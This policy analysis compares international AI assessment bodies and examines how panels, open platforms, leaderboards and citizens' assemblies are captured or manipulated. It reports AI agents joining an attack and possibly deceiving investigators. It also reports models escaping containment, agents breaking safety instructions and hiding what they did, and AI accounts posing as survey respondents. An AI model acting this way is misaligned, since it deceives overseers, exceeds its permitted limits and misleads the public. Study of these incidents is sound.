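The 2026 Hugging Face investigation was a harder test under real conditions. Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits. The agents produced well over a thousand pages. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of records. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, and one summary did not make clear that an action had been malicious and deceptive.

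The investigators give no overall error rate because they could not check everything. They expect that further mistakes remain, and they could not rule out deliberate deception because GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did the analysis, had taken part in the attack. They also say they could not have done a similar investigation in the same time without AI. Working quickly made their findings somewhat less reliable, but a slower investigation would have left governments with only OpenAI's account for longer.

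They checked some of the work against trusted records. They took 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had sent each one. The results suggested that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. They also compared their estimated times with 20 exact times from OpenAI.

An assessment body needs a different check for studies that an AI system has wrongly rejected. Suppose a search returns 10,000 studies, 100 of them relevant, and the system misses 3 of those. If staff reread a random 300 of the roughly 9,700 rejected studies, they would have about a 9% chance of finding any of the three. Panel members could check more efficiently by listing 50 relevant studies before the search and then counting how many the system keeps.

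## How panels and open platforms are captured or manipulated

Spot checks are good at finding honest mistakes. Someone who wants to steer an assessment can work on a step that nobody checks, and both panels and open platforms have several:

| Step | On a panel | On an open platform |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing people | A government or company promotes or blocks a candidate | One person opens many accounts, or a campaign sends its supporters |
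| Gathering evidence | A developer releases only favourable results | A developer tests many versions in private and publishes the best |
| Combining judgements | Delegates hold out for weaker wording | Accounts vote together |
| Signs of trouble | Changes that the evidence does not support; members' undeclared ties | Bursts of similar votes; accounts that always agree |

A government or company that wants to steer a panel usually has to influence particular people whose names are public, while on an open platform it can stay anonymous and rely on a large number of contributions.

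### Governments and the IPCC's wording

Delegates can openly press for changes when they approve an IPCC summary. In Madrid in November 1995, the oil exporters Saudi Arabia and Kuwait opposed a sentence that attributed part of the recent warming to people. After trying many adjectives, delegates kept the sentence but gave the two countries a milder word, agreeing that the evidence suggested a "discernible" human influence.

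Governments also apply pressure in writing. In October 2021, the BBC reported on leaked comments on the IPCC's draft sixth assessment report on cutting emissions. Saudi Arabia wanted to delete references to the need for urgent action, an Australian official rejected the conclusion that coal-fired power stations had to close, and Brazil and Argentina objected to passages about eating less meat. The IPCC would have published the comments anyway, so the leak mainly made them public sooner.

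Readers can rarely tell from an IPCC review comment alone whether its author is lobbying or reviewing, since a country that exports beef also has scientists who study cattle. A change to the summary that the underlying chapter does not support is a better sign of pressure. Outsiders can look for such changes because the IPCC publishes both the summary and the chapter.

The UN AI Panel has no approval session, but governments still have power over it. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) allows the Assembly to reconsider the Panel's terms during a planned 2027 review of the UN's digital agreements. Members who want the Panel to continue know this, so governments can put pressure on them without making threats.

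### Appointments

In February 2001, a lobbyist for the oil company ExxonMobil sent the White House a memo asking whether the United States could have Robert Watson, the IPCC's chair, replaced. In April 2002, governments elected Rajendra Pachauri over Watson by 76 votes to 49, with American support. It is unclear whether ExxonMobil's request decided the election, because many developing countries wanted a chair from the developing world.

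Governments argued about the UN AI Panel's members before the Panel had written anything. The General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. Ukraine abstained, citing a potential conflict of interest involving an expert whom Russia had nominated. The Inquirer reported that the American delegate complained of "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the Panel and warned that authoritarian governments might influence international bodies. The UN Secretary-General answered that three UN organisations had reviewed the candidates.

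The Panel can have no more than two members of the same nationality or from the same employer. This stops one country or company from packing the Panel, but it doesn't stop several companies with similar interests from doing so.

One expert can also gain influence through a series of appointments that each look reasonable. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) describes Yoshua Bengio's roles. While Bengio chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, the British government gave notice of a £720,000 contract for Mila, the institute he had founded, without competition. Mila could employ writers who answered to him. Bengio also advises a British research programme that granted up to £697,756 to LawZero, a non-profit he founded. The government says the programme's advisers have no say in choosing grants, but it did not answer a House of Lords question about what interests they had declared.

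Kahl describes these as questions for the institutions rather than allegations against Bengio. He objects that each institution checks its own decision, but nobody has to show that they considered how the roles interact.

### The dispute over the UN AI Panel's independence

Criticism of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concerns its funding, its members and its evidence. In July 2026, the Panel thanked the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation, and said it could not have done its work without them. The UN General Assembly had made some dependence on donors likely by asking the UN to support the Panel from existing resources and inviting voluntary contributions.

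In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026), Tucker, Dignum and colleagues object that the Panel named its donors but not the amounts or conditions of their contributions. The Assembly's resolution says that contributions should be public but does not specify how much detail to disclose. The amounts matter because a donor who pays 2% of a budget has much less leverage than one who pays 80%. Tucker and colleagues want donors to pay into a common pool, so that no government's money supports a particular report. Notes below their article disclose that Dignum sat on the UN body that recommended creating the Panel and that their publisher has received Omidyar money.

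The UN is another interested party. Oweke, who represented developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes that UN agencies compete for mandates and donations, and that governments did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to be entrusted with the Panel's secretariat. That office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from other agencies. According to the Panel's FAQ, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work.

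Oweke's count of four members with main posts at large US technology firms matches the United Nations' *Panel Members* page, which lists people from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. The page lists nobody with a post at OpenAI or Anthropic. But it does include a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank and a co-founder of the Spanish company Multiverse Computing, so counting only American firms understates industry's presence. Four people can decide a vote of forty only if it is close. They could have far more influence by drafting the passages about their employers' products.

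Members must declare their interests to the UN, but the Panel had published no declarations when Tucker and colleagues wrote in July. Kahl reports that the UN assessed nominees' declarations beforehand and agreed on safeguards where necessary, including that some would withdraw from certain decisions. If so, the Panel is better protected against conflicts of interest than its critics could see, but readers still can't tell who withdrew from which decisions.

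A panel could exclude every industry employee and still depend on industry for evidence. Tucker and colleagues point out that the Panel warns about developers testing their own products, yet bases many of its claims about AI's abilities on evidence from developers or organisations close to them. The Panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach also relied partly on evidence from OpenAI. The Panel could state beside each main finding who produced the evidence and whether the finding would stand without the developers' own results.

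The most serious accusation came on 25 September, four days after that brief. Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, published in the British newspaper Byline Times, that the Panel has close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies the Panel had assessed. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. This is a significant concession for a body with "independent" in its name, but it does not mean that a conflict changed a finding.

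Nobody has publicly identified a finding that a donor or employer altered. Tucker and colleagues say the gaps they describe are "not evidence of capture". The brief is also mixed evidence of bias towards OpenAI. Its warning about current training methods is bad publicity for any developer, even if critics thought it let OpenAI off too lightly.

### What other bodies disclose

The IPCC, the WHO and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates drugs for the EU, all require experts to declare their interests. They differ in what they do with the declarations:

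| | IPCC | WHO | EMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period covered | Current interests only | The previous four years | Current interests, and three years for past company jobs |
| Who assesses them | The scientists who lead each working group; a committee takes difficult cases | WHO staff, before inviting the expert | Agency staff, for each task |
| Who can see them | Only those handling them, with rare exceptions | Fellow experts, and sometimes the public | Anyone, online |

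The IPCC (2024) makes an author's conflict of interest public only if it cannot resolve the conflict and considers the author irreplaceable. It destroys the disclosure forms five years after the assessment ends, so historians could not check them either.

The IPCC's policy usefully distinguishes conflict from bias. An author has a conflict if they stand to gain materially from what a report says, as a member of an AI panel would if they held shares in an AI company. A strongly held view, such as the conviction that AI is dangerous, is a bias, which the IPCC manages by choosing authors who disagree. The WHO is stricter about opinions. If an expert leads an organisation that has repeatedly taken a fixed public position on the question, the WHO may treat that as an interest to be managed. Under the WHO's *Code of Conduct*, experts also disclose their interests aloud to one another at the outset,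 which needs no budget and would suit a panel that meets online.

Declarations of interests are useful only if people fill them in correctly. For its annual report on independence, the European Medicines Agency (2026) compared the declarations of 934 new experts with their CVs and found errors in 46. Fifteen of the 46 left out recent work for a drug or device company. The agency also checked 225 randomly chosen committee and group members and recorded 23 problems, mostly inconsistencies in the paperwork. None had allowed an expert to take part in a discussion from which a competing interest should have excluded them. The agency was auditing itself, and zero cases among 225 people is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.3%. However, neither the IPCC nor the UN AI Panel publishes comparable figures.

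Strict conflict-of-interest rules shrink the pool of experts. When two members told the EMA in 2025 that they intended to join drug companies, it immediately barred them from all its work. Under an equivalent rule, the UN AI Panel would lose its four members from US technology firms. According to Citeline's *EMA’s Conflict Of Interest Rules Must Not Limit Access To Experts*, the European drug industry's federation warns that interpreting the rules strictly could worsen a shortage of specialists. The federation has an interest in looser rules, but the warning is plausible for AI, where companies employ many of the people who have trained the largest models.

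Those people can inform a panel without sitting on it. The EMA gets specialist advice from expert witnesses, and the WHO invites company representatives to present their views but not to make the assessment. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested a similar compromise, with nobody from industry or government on the main committee and at most three industry-linked experts in each working group.

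The UN AI Panel could easily publish its members' declarations of interest and the amount each donor gives, and it would benefit from doing so even if it has nothing to hide. InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* points out that allegations of conflict can undermine a report even when the panel that wrote it is fully competent.

### False accounts and organised voters

Participants on an open platform don't submit CVs that can be checked. Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that without a trusted authority to vouch for identities, a network can almost never rule out that one person controls many of them.

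Public consultations have already suffered such attacks. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million fake comments supporting the repeal, and a 19-year-old student produced 7.7 million opposing it. Investigators with legal powers took four years to publish these figures, long after the commission had repealed the rule.

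The damage from false accounts depends on how the platform combines answers. Suppose 1,000 honest people split evenly on a question, and an attacker adds 100 accounts that all vote yes. The result is 600 votes out of 1,100, or 54.5%. If the 1,000 people give estimates instead, and the 100 accounts all enter the highest possible figure, the median moves to the middle of 1,100 answers. That is roughly the 550th honest answer counting from the lowest, so the published figure is now the honest 55th percentile. With *n* honest people and *m* false accounts, the median lands at this percentile of the honest answers:

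50 + 50 × *m*/*n*

An attacker needs as many fake accounts as there are honest respondents to push the median all the way to the top. The mean is easier to move. If 1,000 honest answers average 10% and the attacker uses 100 fake accounts to submit answers of 100%, the mean rises to about 18%.

How easily fake accounts can shift a forecast depends on how many people answer the question, not on the platform's total membership. Only 14 people had answered the Metaculus question about whether OpenAI's agents copied its model weights. Seven fake accounts, all giving very high forecasts, would have moved an unweighted median to the 75th percentile of the honest forecasts.

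Bridging-based ranking makes a statement harder to promote, because an attacker has to win support in every camp, but it can make a statement easier to block. Suppose a statement has 65% support in both a camp of 900 people and a camp of 100. Fifty false accounts that oppose it would reduce its support in a simple vote from 65% to 62%. If those accounts first vote like the smaller camp, so that the software places them there, they would reduce support in that camp to 43%. In their simulations of Community Notes, Truong and colleagues found that 5% to 20% of raters, acting together, could suppress helpful notes of their choice.

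Real people can distort a result just as much without breaking any rule. If 100,000 specialists are evenly divided on a statement, and 3% of its supporters respond but only 2% of its opponents do, the vote is 1,500 to 1,000, or 60% in favour. To get the same percentage from 1,000 evenly split honest voters, an attacker would need to add 250 false accounts. A campaign group could produce that difference in response rates with one email to its members, and no identity check would detect it, because every voter was eligible.

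### How companies game leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, the best-known public ranking of AI models, is an open platform that companies have strong reasons to influence. Visitors enter a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns millions of these votes into a score for each model, and companies quote the scores in their advertising.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site favoured a few large developers. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025. Developers could publish only their best score. Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 openly available models had received about 30% between them. A company can use such data to train its next model to please the site's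 visitors.

Testing many versions and choosing the one with the highest score inflates the result even if the versions are equally good. Chance makes some scores too high and others too low, and the highest of 27 scores will on average be about two standard errors above the true value. If the standard error is 10 points, the company gains about 20 points by luck. In practice the versions differ in quality, so some of the difference between their scores is real.

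LMArena, which runs the site, replied that its policy on private testing was public and open to every developer, and that a company does not treat others unfairly by submitting more versions. It also disputed some of the figures and called the paper's simulation flawed, because the highest-scoring of several models may actually be better. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since several of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and LMArena has since sold evaluation services to developers. LMArena is right that picking the best version is ordinary product development, but readers of the rankings need to know how many versions a company tried. LMArena could also remove most of the luck by scoring each model only on votes cast after its release.

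The version of Meta's Llama 4 that reached second place on LMArena had been tuned for conversation and was not the one the public could download. When LMArena added the downloadable version, that version ranked about 32nd. LMArena said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and it changed its own rules.

Outsiders can also vote dishonestly. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), Huang, Nasr and colleagues identified with more than 95% accuracy which model had written an answer, although the site hides the models' names. An attacker who can do this can always vote for the same company's models. In an offline simulation, about 1,000 votes were enough to change the ranking. The researchers told the site's developers, who added defences.

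### AI systems that pose as participants

Until recently, faking a participant who gave sensible written answers took some human labour. *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI program that answers surveys in the character of an invented person. The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 checks designed to catch inattentive or automated respondents, at a cost of about five cents per survey. Seven national polls before the 2024 US presidential election were so close that between 10 and 52 such responses in each would have changed which candidate was ahead. The study did not measure how many survey respondents are programs today.

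AI accounts can pass for people in written discussion too. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Some accounts claimed personal histories, such as being a trauma counsellor. The researchers reported that no user had said they suspected an AI was writing. After an outcry over the lack of consent, they did not publish the study, so nobody has reviewed its claims about how persuasive the comments were.

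An attacker also wants the accounts to work together without looking alike. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025) describes a simulated social network in which some AI agents promoted a common message. Telling these agents who their teammates were produced almost as much coordination as letting them plan together. The simulation had no suspicious humans or moderators, but the 1,200 OpenAI agents that exchanged messages in 2026 coordinated on real systems without anyone asking them to.

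Platforms have usually caught fake accounts by looking for copied text and simultaneous votes. AI systems can easily avoid both by varying their wording and timing. An assessor should therefore assume that an anonymous online vote may include AI participants when money or power is at stake, even if the data show nothing suspicious.

### Why a lottery is harder to rig

People cannot volunteer for a citizens' assembly unless the organisers invite them. Suppose that a lobby had 1,000 loyal supporters among Belgium's nearly 12 million people when the foreign ministry recruited its panel on AI. With 16,200 invitations sent at random, about one or two of those supporters would have been invited on average. Even if they all accepted, each would have had about a 5% chance of being among the 60 members chosen from 1,170 volunteers. The lobby would therefore have had roughly a 7% chance of getting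 even one seat, whereas all 1,000 supporters could have voted on an open website.

To pack an assembly chosen by lot, an attacker has to corrupt the recruitment, for example by altering the address list or the final draw. Organisers can make this difficult by publishing an anonymised list of the volunteers, generating 1,000 possible assemblies that all meet the quotas, and drawing a three-digit number in public to choose one. It is harder to protect members whose names are known, because sixty people are few enough to bribe or threaten individually. This is a reason to keep the names private until the assembly has voted.

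This protection depends on random invitations. When organisers recruit from people who have signed up to take online surveys, as Meta's polling firm did, an attacker can sign up too. Several days of live discussion would probably expose most AI participants for now, but not people paid by a lobby.

### What the defences cost

Platforms have four main defences against false participants, and all of them give up some openness or privacy.

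| Defence | What it stops | What gets past it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity documents | Cheap false accounts | Real people whom someone pays or organises | Excludes people without papers or with reason to stay anonymous |
| Proof of personhood | Many accounts for one person | Rented or stolen credentials | May require biometric data |
| Reputation weights | New throwaway accounts | Patient attackers | Newcomers and dissenters count for less |
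| Random audits | Large groups of false accounts | A few false accounts | Intrudes on the people selected |

Identity checks work mainly by making fake accounts more expensive. Turning an even vote of 1,000 people into a 60% majority takes 250 fake accounts, which cost $12.50 at five cents each. If a check raised the price to $20 per account, they would cost $5,000, which would deter a prankster but not a large company. The check may also deter honest people. If 300 of the 1,000 left rather than upload a passport, and the rest were still evenly split, the attacker would need only 175 accounts. The people most likely to leave include employees who want to report a problem at their own company and researchers in countries that punish criticism.

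Proof of personhood is meant to show that each account belongs to a different human without revealing who they are. The best-known scheme, World, scans people's irises. Kenya suspended it in 2023 and Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting data in 2024, both over privacy. Governments could issue similar credentials from existing identity records, but participants would have to trust their government not to link the credential to their votes. No such scheme shows that the credential holder wrote the answers submitted with it, because the holder can let an AI system write them or rent the credential to someone else.

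Platforms can also give more weight to people with a good record, as Community Notes does when it ignores raters who often disagree with the eventual verdict. An attacker used to need real skill to earn that weight. Now that AI systems forecast about as well as the best humans, one person could run hundreds of accounts that forecast football and inflation accurately for a year, then coordinate false answers to a question about AI regulation. A platform can limit the damage by capping each account's weight and by giving accounts that nearly always agree less combined weight than independent ones.

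Random audits invade the fewest people's privacy. Suppose that 100 of 1,100 accounts are false, and the organisers ask 30 randomly chosen participants to join a short video call. If the call reliably exposes impostors, the organisers have about a 94% chance of finding at least one, and more than 1,000 participants never have to identify themselves. Finding one false account among 30 proves that a problem exists but gives little indication of its size, so the organisers would need to check a larger sample before publishing the vote.

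An assessment body needs these defences only when it counts people, as in a vote. An editor can check whether a test result or court document is genuine even if the person who submitted it is anonymous or uses ten names. A body could therefore accept evidence from anyone and restrict voting to people whose identity it has verified or whom it has chosen by lot. Accepting evidence from anyone could still overwhelm editors, because AI systems can invent plausible incident reports much faster than editors can check them.

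## Why governments accept or ignore an assessment

Governments can ignore an assessment even if it is accurate, up to date and free of manipulation. Whether they use it depends partly on the assessor's authority, which has three possible sources. An assessor has a mandate if states have formally asked for its judgement. It has a scientific reputation if other researchers respect its members and its past work has held up. It has public consent if the people affected accept that it is entitled to speak, even when they dislike its conclusions.

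| Kind of body | Mandate from states | Scientific reputation | Public consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel appointed by governments | Yes, until they withdraw it | Depends on its members and methods | Indirect, through the governments |
| Panel founded by scientists | No | Yes, if its work holds up | Little claim to it |
| Open online platform | Only if a ministry agrees to use it | Only through a record of accuracy | Weak, because participants choose themselves |
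| Citizens' assembly | Yes, if a government or parliament convenes it | Borrowed from its expert witnesses | The strongest claim, though most people never take part |

### The vote on the UN AI Panel

The UN AI Panel has the widest mandate of any assessor of AI. In February 2026, 117 countries, or 61% of the General Assembly, voted to appoint its members. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against, while 72 countries cast no vote. Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia supported the Panel, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*.

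The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Desmarais, in *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*, also quotes her as saying that AI governance is not for the UN to dictate. The Panel had not yet written anything, so she was objecting to the UN's role rather than to the science, and improving the quality of the Panel's reports would not resolve her objection.

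The Panel cannot dictate anything, but its work feeds into negotiations. The resolution that created it also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss possible rules. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the Panel must present its findings at every Dialogue. The chairs of the next Dialogue, in May 2027, must also seek "common understandings" among governments on their priorities for governing AI.

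Some of the Panel's supporters set conditions. According to the UN's record of the meeting, Britain urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. China wanted the Panel to concentrate on helping countries build their own AI capacity. Meeting one demand does little to meet the other, so the Panel could convince Britain of its rigour and still disappoint a government that wanted practical help.

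American opposition matters more than one vote in 193 because most of the leading AI developers are American. The Panel cannot make them hand over evidence, and the US government, which is best placed to do so, rejects the Panel's mandate. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, urged countries to form partnerships among free-market economies instead of a global framework for governing AI (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

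Despite this opposition, the Panel has so far been able to draw on American evidence. It used the account OpenAI published of the Hugging Face breach, and two of its members are American academics, the most its rules allow from any country. The opposition probably does more to limit how the findings are used, because American officials have the most direct power over the developers but little political reason to cite a body their government voted against.

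Their position may change. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that the EU renewed its push for a global agreement on AI after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. But the president still decides how the United States votes at the UN.

### Who backed the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* has a looser mandate. The British government commissioned the 2026 edition and housed its secretariat in the UK's AI Security Institute, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated representatives to its advisory panel. The 2026 edition's backers included Britain, China and the EU, but not the United States, which had backed the first edition a year earlier.

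American officials commented on drafts of the second edition but still declined to support the final version. They gave no public reason, so they may have objected to the text, or they may have been withdrawing from international agreements in general.

Government backing also means less for Bengio's report than for IPCC reports, because the IPCC's member governments approve the summary line by line. A country that nominates an adviser to Bengio's report has not agreed to any particular sentence in it. Australia's industry department, for example, summarises the findings of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* on its website and names the Australian adviser. This shows official attention but doesn't commit Australia to a policy.

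### A panel with a place in the law

The EU has given a group of scientists a formal role in enforcing its AI Act. The European Commission appointed 60 experts to the Act's scientific panel for renewable two-year terms. The Commission publishes their declarations of interest, which critics have asked the UN AI Panel to do. Bengio, who leads both international assessments, is also a member.

The panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Under the Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the stricter rules on the most powerful models. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons.

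At least a simple majority of the panel's members must vote for an alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, an unofficial copy of the rules. With 60 members, that means 31 votes. The AI Office must then decide within two weeks whether to act. It can demand information from the company, evaluate the model itself, or ask the company to restrict or withdraw the model, but it can also close the alert without doing anything. Springlex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025) adds that the two weeks start only when the alert is complete, and that the Office may ask for more information first.

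By early December 2026, neither the panel nor the Commission had announced a qualified alert, though the panel could have issued one privately through the secure system it uses for alerts. The panel has influenced enforcement in other ways. At a special meeting on 9 October, members discussed recent cases in which companies lost control of their models. They then contributed to the questions that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Office asked about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, including whether it had affected the EU and what the company had changed since.

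The UN AI Panel could have written the same questions, but the companies would have had no legal duty to answer. The EU can compel American developers to answer because they want to sell in Europe, so it doesn't need Washington's support. But the Act generally exempts tests that a company runs before releasing a model, and this exemption may cover the Hugging Face breach. The AI Office has only about 40 people in its safety unit, according to New York Times reporting summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). An alert would be little use if the Office lacked the staff to investigate it.

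### Reputation without a mandate

The International Panel on the Information Environment shows that scientists can organise a large international assessment body without a government mandate. Researchers founded it in 2023 to assess threats such as online misinformation. They modelled it on the IPCC but left governments out, and registered it in Switzerland as an independent organisation. More than 200 researchers from 55 countries were involved at its launch.

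The panel could start quickly because it didn't have to wait for a UN resolution. Within months it had published a review of 588 studies on countering misinformation. The best-supported methods included labelling misleading posts and giving people corrections. In June 2025 the Guardian reported the findings of another review by the panel, on climate misinformation.

Press coverage is a weak sign of the panel's influence, and the clearest test of that influence so far went badly. In January 2025, less than two years after the panel's first review, Meta announced that it would stop paying outside fact-checkers in the United States. The decision was still partly consistent with the evidence, because Meta replaced the fact-checkers with a version of Community Notes, which also gives readers corrections. But neither Meta nor any government had to explain how its policy fitted the panel's findings.

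Building a reputation also takes longer than receiving a mandate. The General Assembly gave the UN AI Panel its authority with one vote, while a self-appointed panel has to earn attention with each report. However, governments cannot abolish a self-appointed panel whose conclusions they dislike, though its donors can stop funding it.

### What happens to citizens' recommendations

Taiwan's vTaiwan project, which uses Polis to find statements that opposing groups accept, has the best-known record of turning online consultation into policy. In its most famous success, a 2015 consultation about Uber, participants who had disagreed about the company agreed on issues such as insurance and registration, and the government used many of their points in new rules for ride-hailing.

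By 2018, vTaiwan had considered 26 issues, and its supporters said that more than 80% of them had led to government action. That action did not always change the law. In one consultation, participants agreed on how shops could sell alcohol online without selling it to children. The government put their proposals into a draft bill in 2016, but online sales remained illegal for years afterwards.

The rate is also weak evidence of how vTaiwan would do on harder subjects. Organisers usually needed a ministry's cooperation before they opened a consultation, so officials could keep out questions they had already decided. Ministries also did not have to follow the result. *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (Horton, MIT Technology Review, 2018) quotes Jason Hsu, a legislator who had helped to set up the project, calling it "a tiger without teeth". Join, a separate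 government platform, gives petitioners a modest right that vTaiwan lacked, since officials must respond to any petition with 5,000 signatures.

Citizens' assemblies elsewhere appear to get many of their recommendations carried out. In *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* (2020), the OECD had data on this for only 55 of almost 300 cases. Authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations in 76% of those 55 cases, and all of them in 36%. The rates across all cases may be much lower, because organisers are probably more likely to keep track of recommendations that were carried out.

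Authorities also choose the recommendations that are easiest to adopt. *Cherry-picking participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2018) followed 571 proposals from local consultations in Spain. A proposal was more likely to be adopted if it was cheap, did not challenge existing policy and had support within the administration. A citizens' panel would probably have more success asking for clearer labels on chatbots than asking for a limit on how powerful models may become.

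Reported adoption rates depend heavily on who does the counting. In 2020, a French citizens' convention on climate change made 149 proposals, and President Emmanuel Macron promised to take 146 of them forward. The government later weakened or dropped many. When the members met again in February 2021, they gave the government an average score of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their proposals, while ministers maintained that they were carrying out most of the proposals.

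Ireland has gone further by putting some recommendations to a national vote. Voters approved same-sex marriage in 2015 with 62% and the legalisation of abortion in 2018 with 66%, in both cases after randomly chosen citizens had recommended a change. But on the same day as the marriage vote, 73% of voters rejected a proposal to lower the minimum age for presidents, which came from the same group that had recommended same-sex marriage. Recommendations by a small group of citizens can help a government raise a difficult subject, but they don't prove that the wider public agrees.

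### Do people accept results they dislike?

Survey experiments can test public consent more directly. Researchers describe a decision to each participant, randomly vary who made it and what they decided, and ask whether the participant accepts it.

*The Legitimacy of Representation* (Arnesen and Peters, 2018) found that people in Norway were more willing to accept a decision if those who made it were similar to themselves or were experts on the subject. This is a reason to involve both citizens and specialists. Adding two members of the public to a panel of professors might not help much, though, because most people would still see it as a panel of professors.

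People's acceptance of a decision usually depends more on the result than on who made it. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019), by Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, reports many experiments, some with invented scenarios and some in real settings. Liking the outcome was by far the strongest influence on whether people accepted it. Fair procedures had some effect, but governments could gain little acceptance by changing their procedures.

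Involving citizens can reduce political support. *Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (Van Dijk and Lefevere, 2023) asked 3,102 people in Belgium about decisions made with and without a mini-public. Compared with a decision by politicians alone, a mini-public increased political support if the government adopted all its recommendations, but reduced it if the government did not. A government that expects to reject the advice would therefore keep more support by not asking for it.

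These experiments concern policy decisions, whereas an assessment mostly states findings. People may judge a finding less by whether they like it, since nobody gets to choose how well an AI model writes malicious software. But opponents of regulation still have a reason to doubt a report that AI is dangerous, as do people who fear AI when a report is reassuring. A fair process probably helps most with people who have no strong opinion beforehand.

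### Does government involvement cost candour?

Involving governments in an assessment is supposed to make them more likely to accept it, but also to make it less frank. Oweke describes a dispute about government involvement during the negotiations over the UN AI Panel. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say in the Panel's administration and more influence over nominations. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence and largely got their way, but the United States still voted against the Panel.

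The IPCC gives its member governments far more control than the UN AI Panel does, but that has not secured lasting acceptance either. In January 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the IPCC, although American delegates had approved its summaries for more than three decades. The same administration rejected both panels and has also left other international bodies, so these cases are weak evidence of how most governments behave. They do show that neither more nor less government control can win over a government that objects to international assessment itself.

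The evidence on candour is also mixed. Governments had no veto over the brief on the Hugging Face breach by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and the Panel's announcement was blunt. It warned that agents may knowingly violate safety instructions and conceal what they do, and that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". With a veto, delegates from countries with large AI industries would probably have tried to soften that last phrase. However, the phrase comes from a press release, and even at the IPCC governments do not approve press releases line by line.

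Although the Panel was free from governments, it was not equally frank about everything. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) criticises the definition of AI in the Panel's July report for leaving out the people who develop and train the systems. The definition builds on earlier ones from the OECD and the EU's AI Act, but makes the designers even less visible. Salvaggio thinks the Panel was trying to look neutral, and that obscuring who is responsible is itself political. The Panel did not avoid the subject altogether, since the same report states that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of one kind of harm.

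The IPCC's governments were also most cautious about responsibility. In the cases described earlier, they removed figures that sorted countries by their emissions, while the contested passage on cumulative emissions grew longer. Government approval therefore seems more likely to remove statements about who caused a problem than statements about how serious it is. But scientists who want to appear neutral may leave out statements about responsibility without any government asking them to.

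## How a fast international assessment could combine the parts

Proposals for an international assessment of AI differ most over how much control governments should have. In August 2024, before the UN AI Panel existed, Pouget and colleagues recommended two reports. Scientists and governments would write one together at the UN over several years, much as they do at the IPCC, and it would cover AI's benefits and risks. Independent scientists would write the other every year, covering only the risks of the most advanced systems, and governments would do little more than endorse its questions. The slow report would win political support while the fast one kept up with the technology. But the two would partly duplicate each other, and governments could easily ignore a fast report they had hardly been involved in.

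The UN instead created a panel of scientists whose yearly reports don't need government approval. Pouget and colleagues had warned that such a body might dilute the treatment of AI's risks and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. Independent scientists now publish two yearly reports, but there is no slower report that governments have approved.

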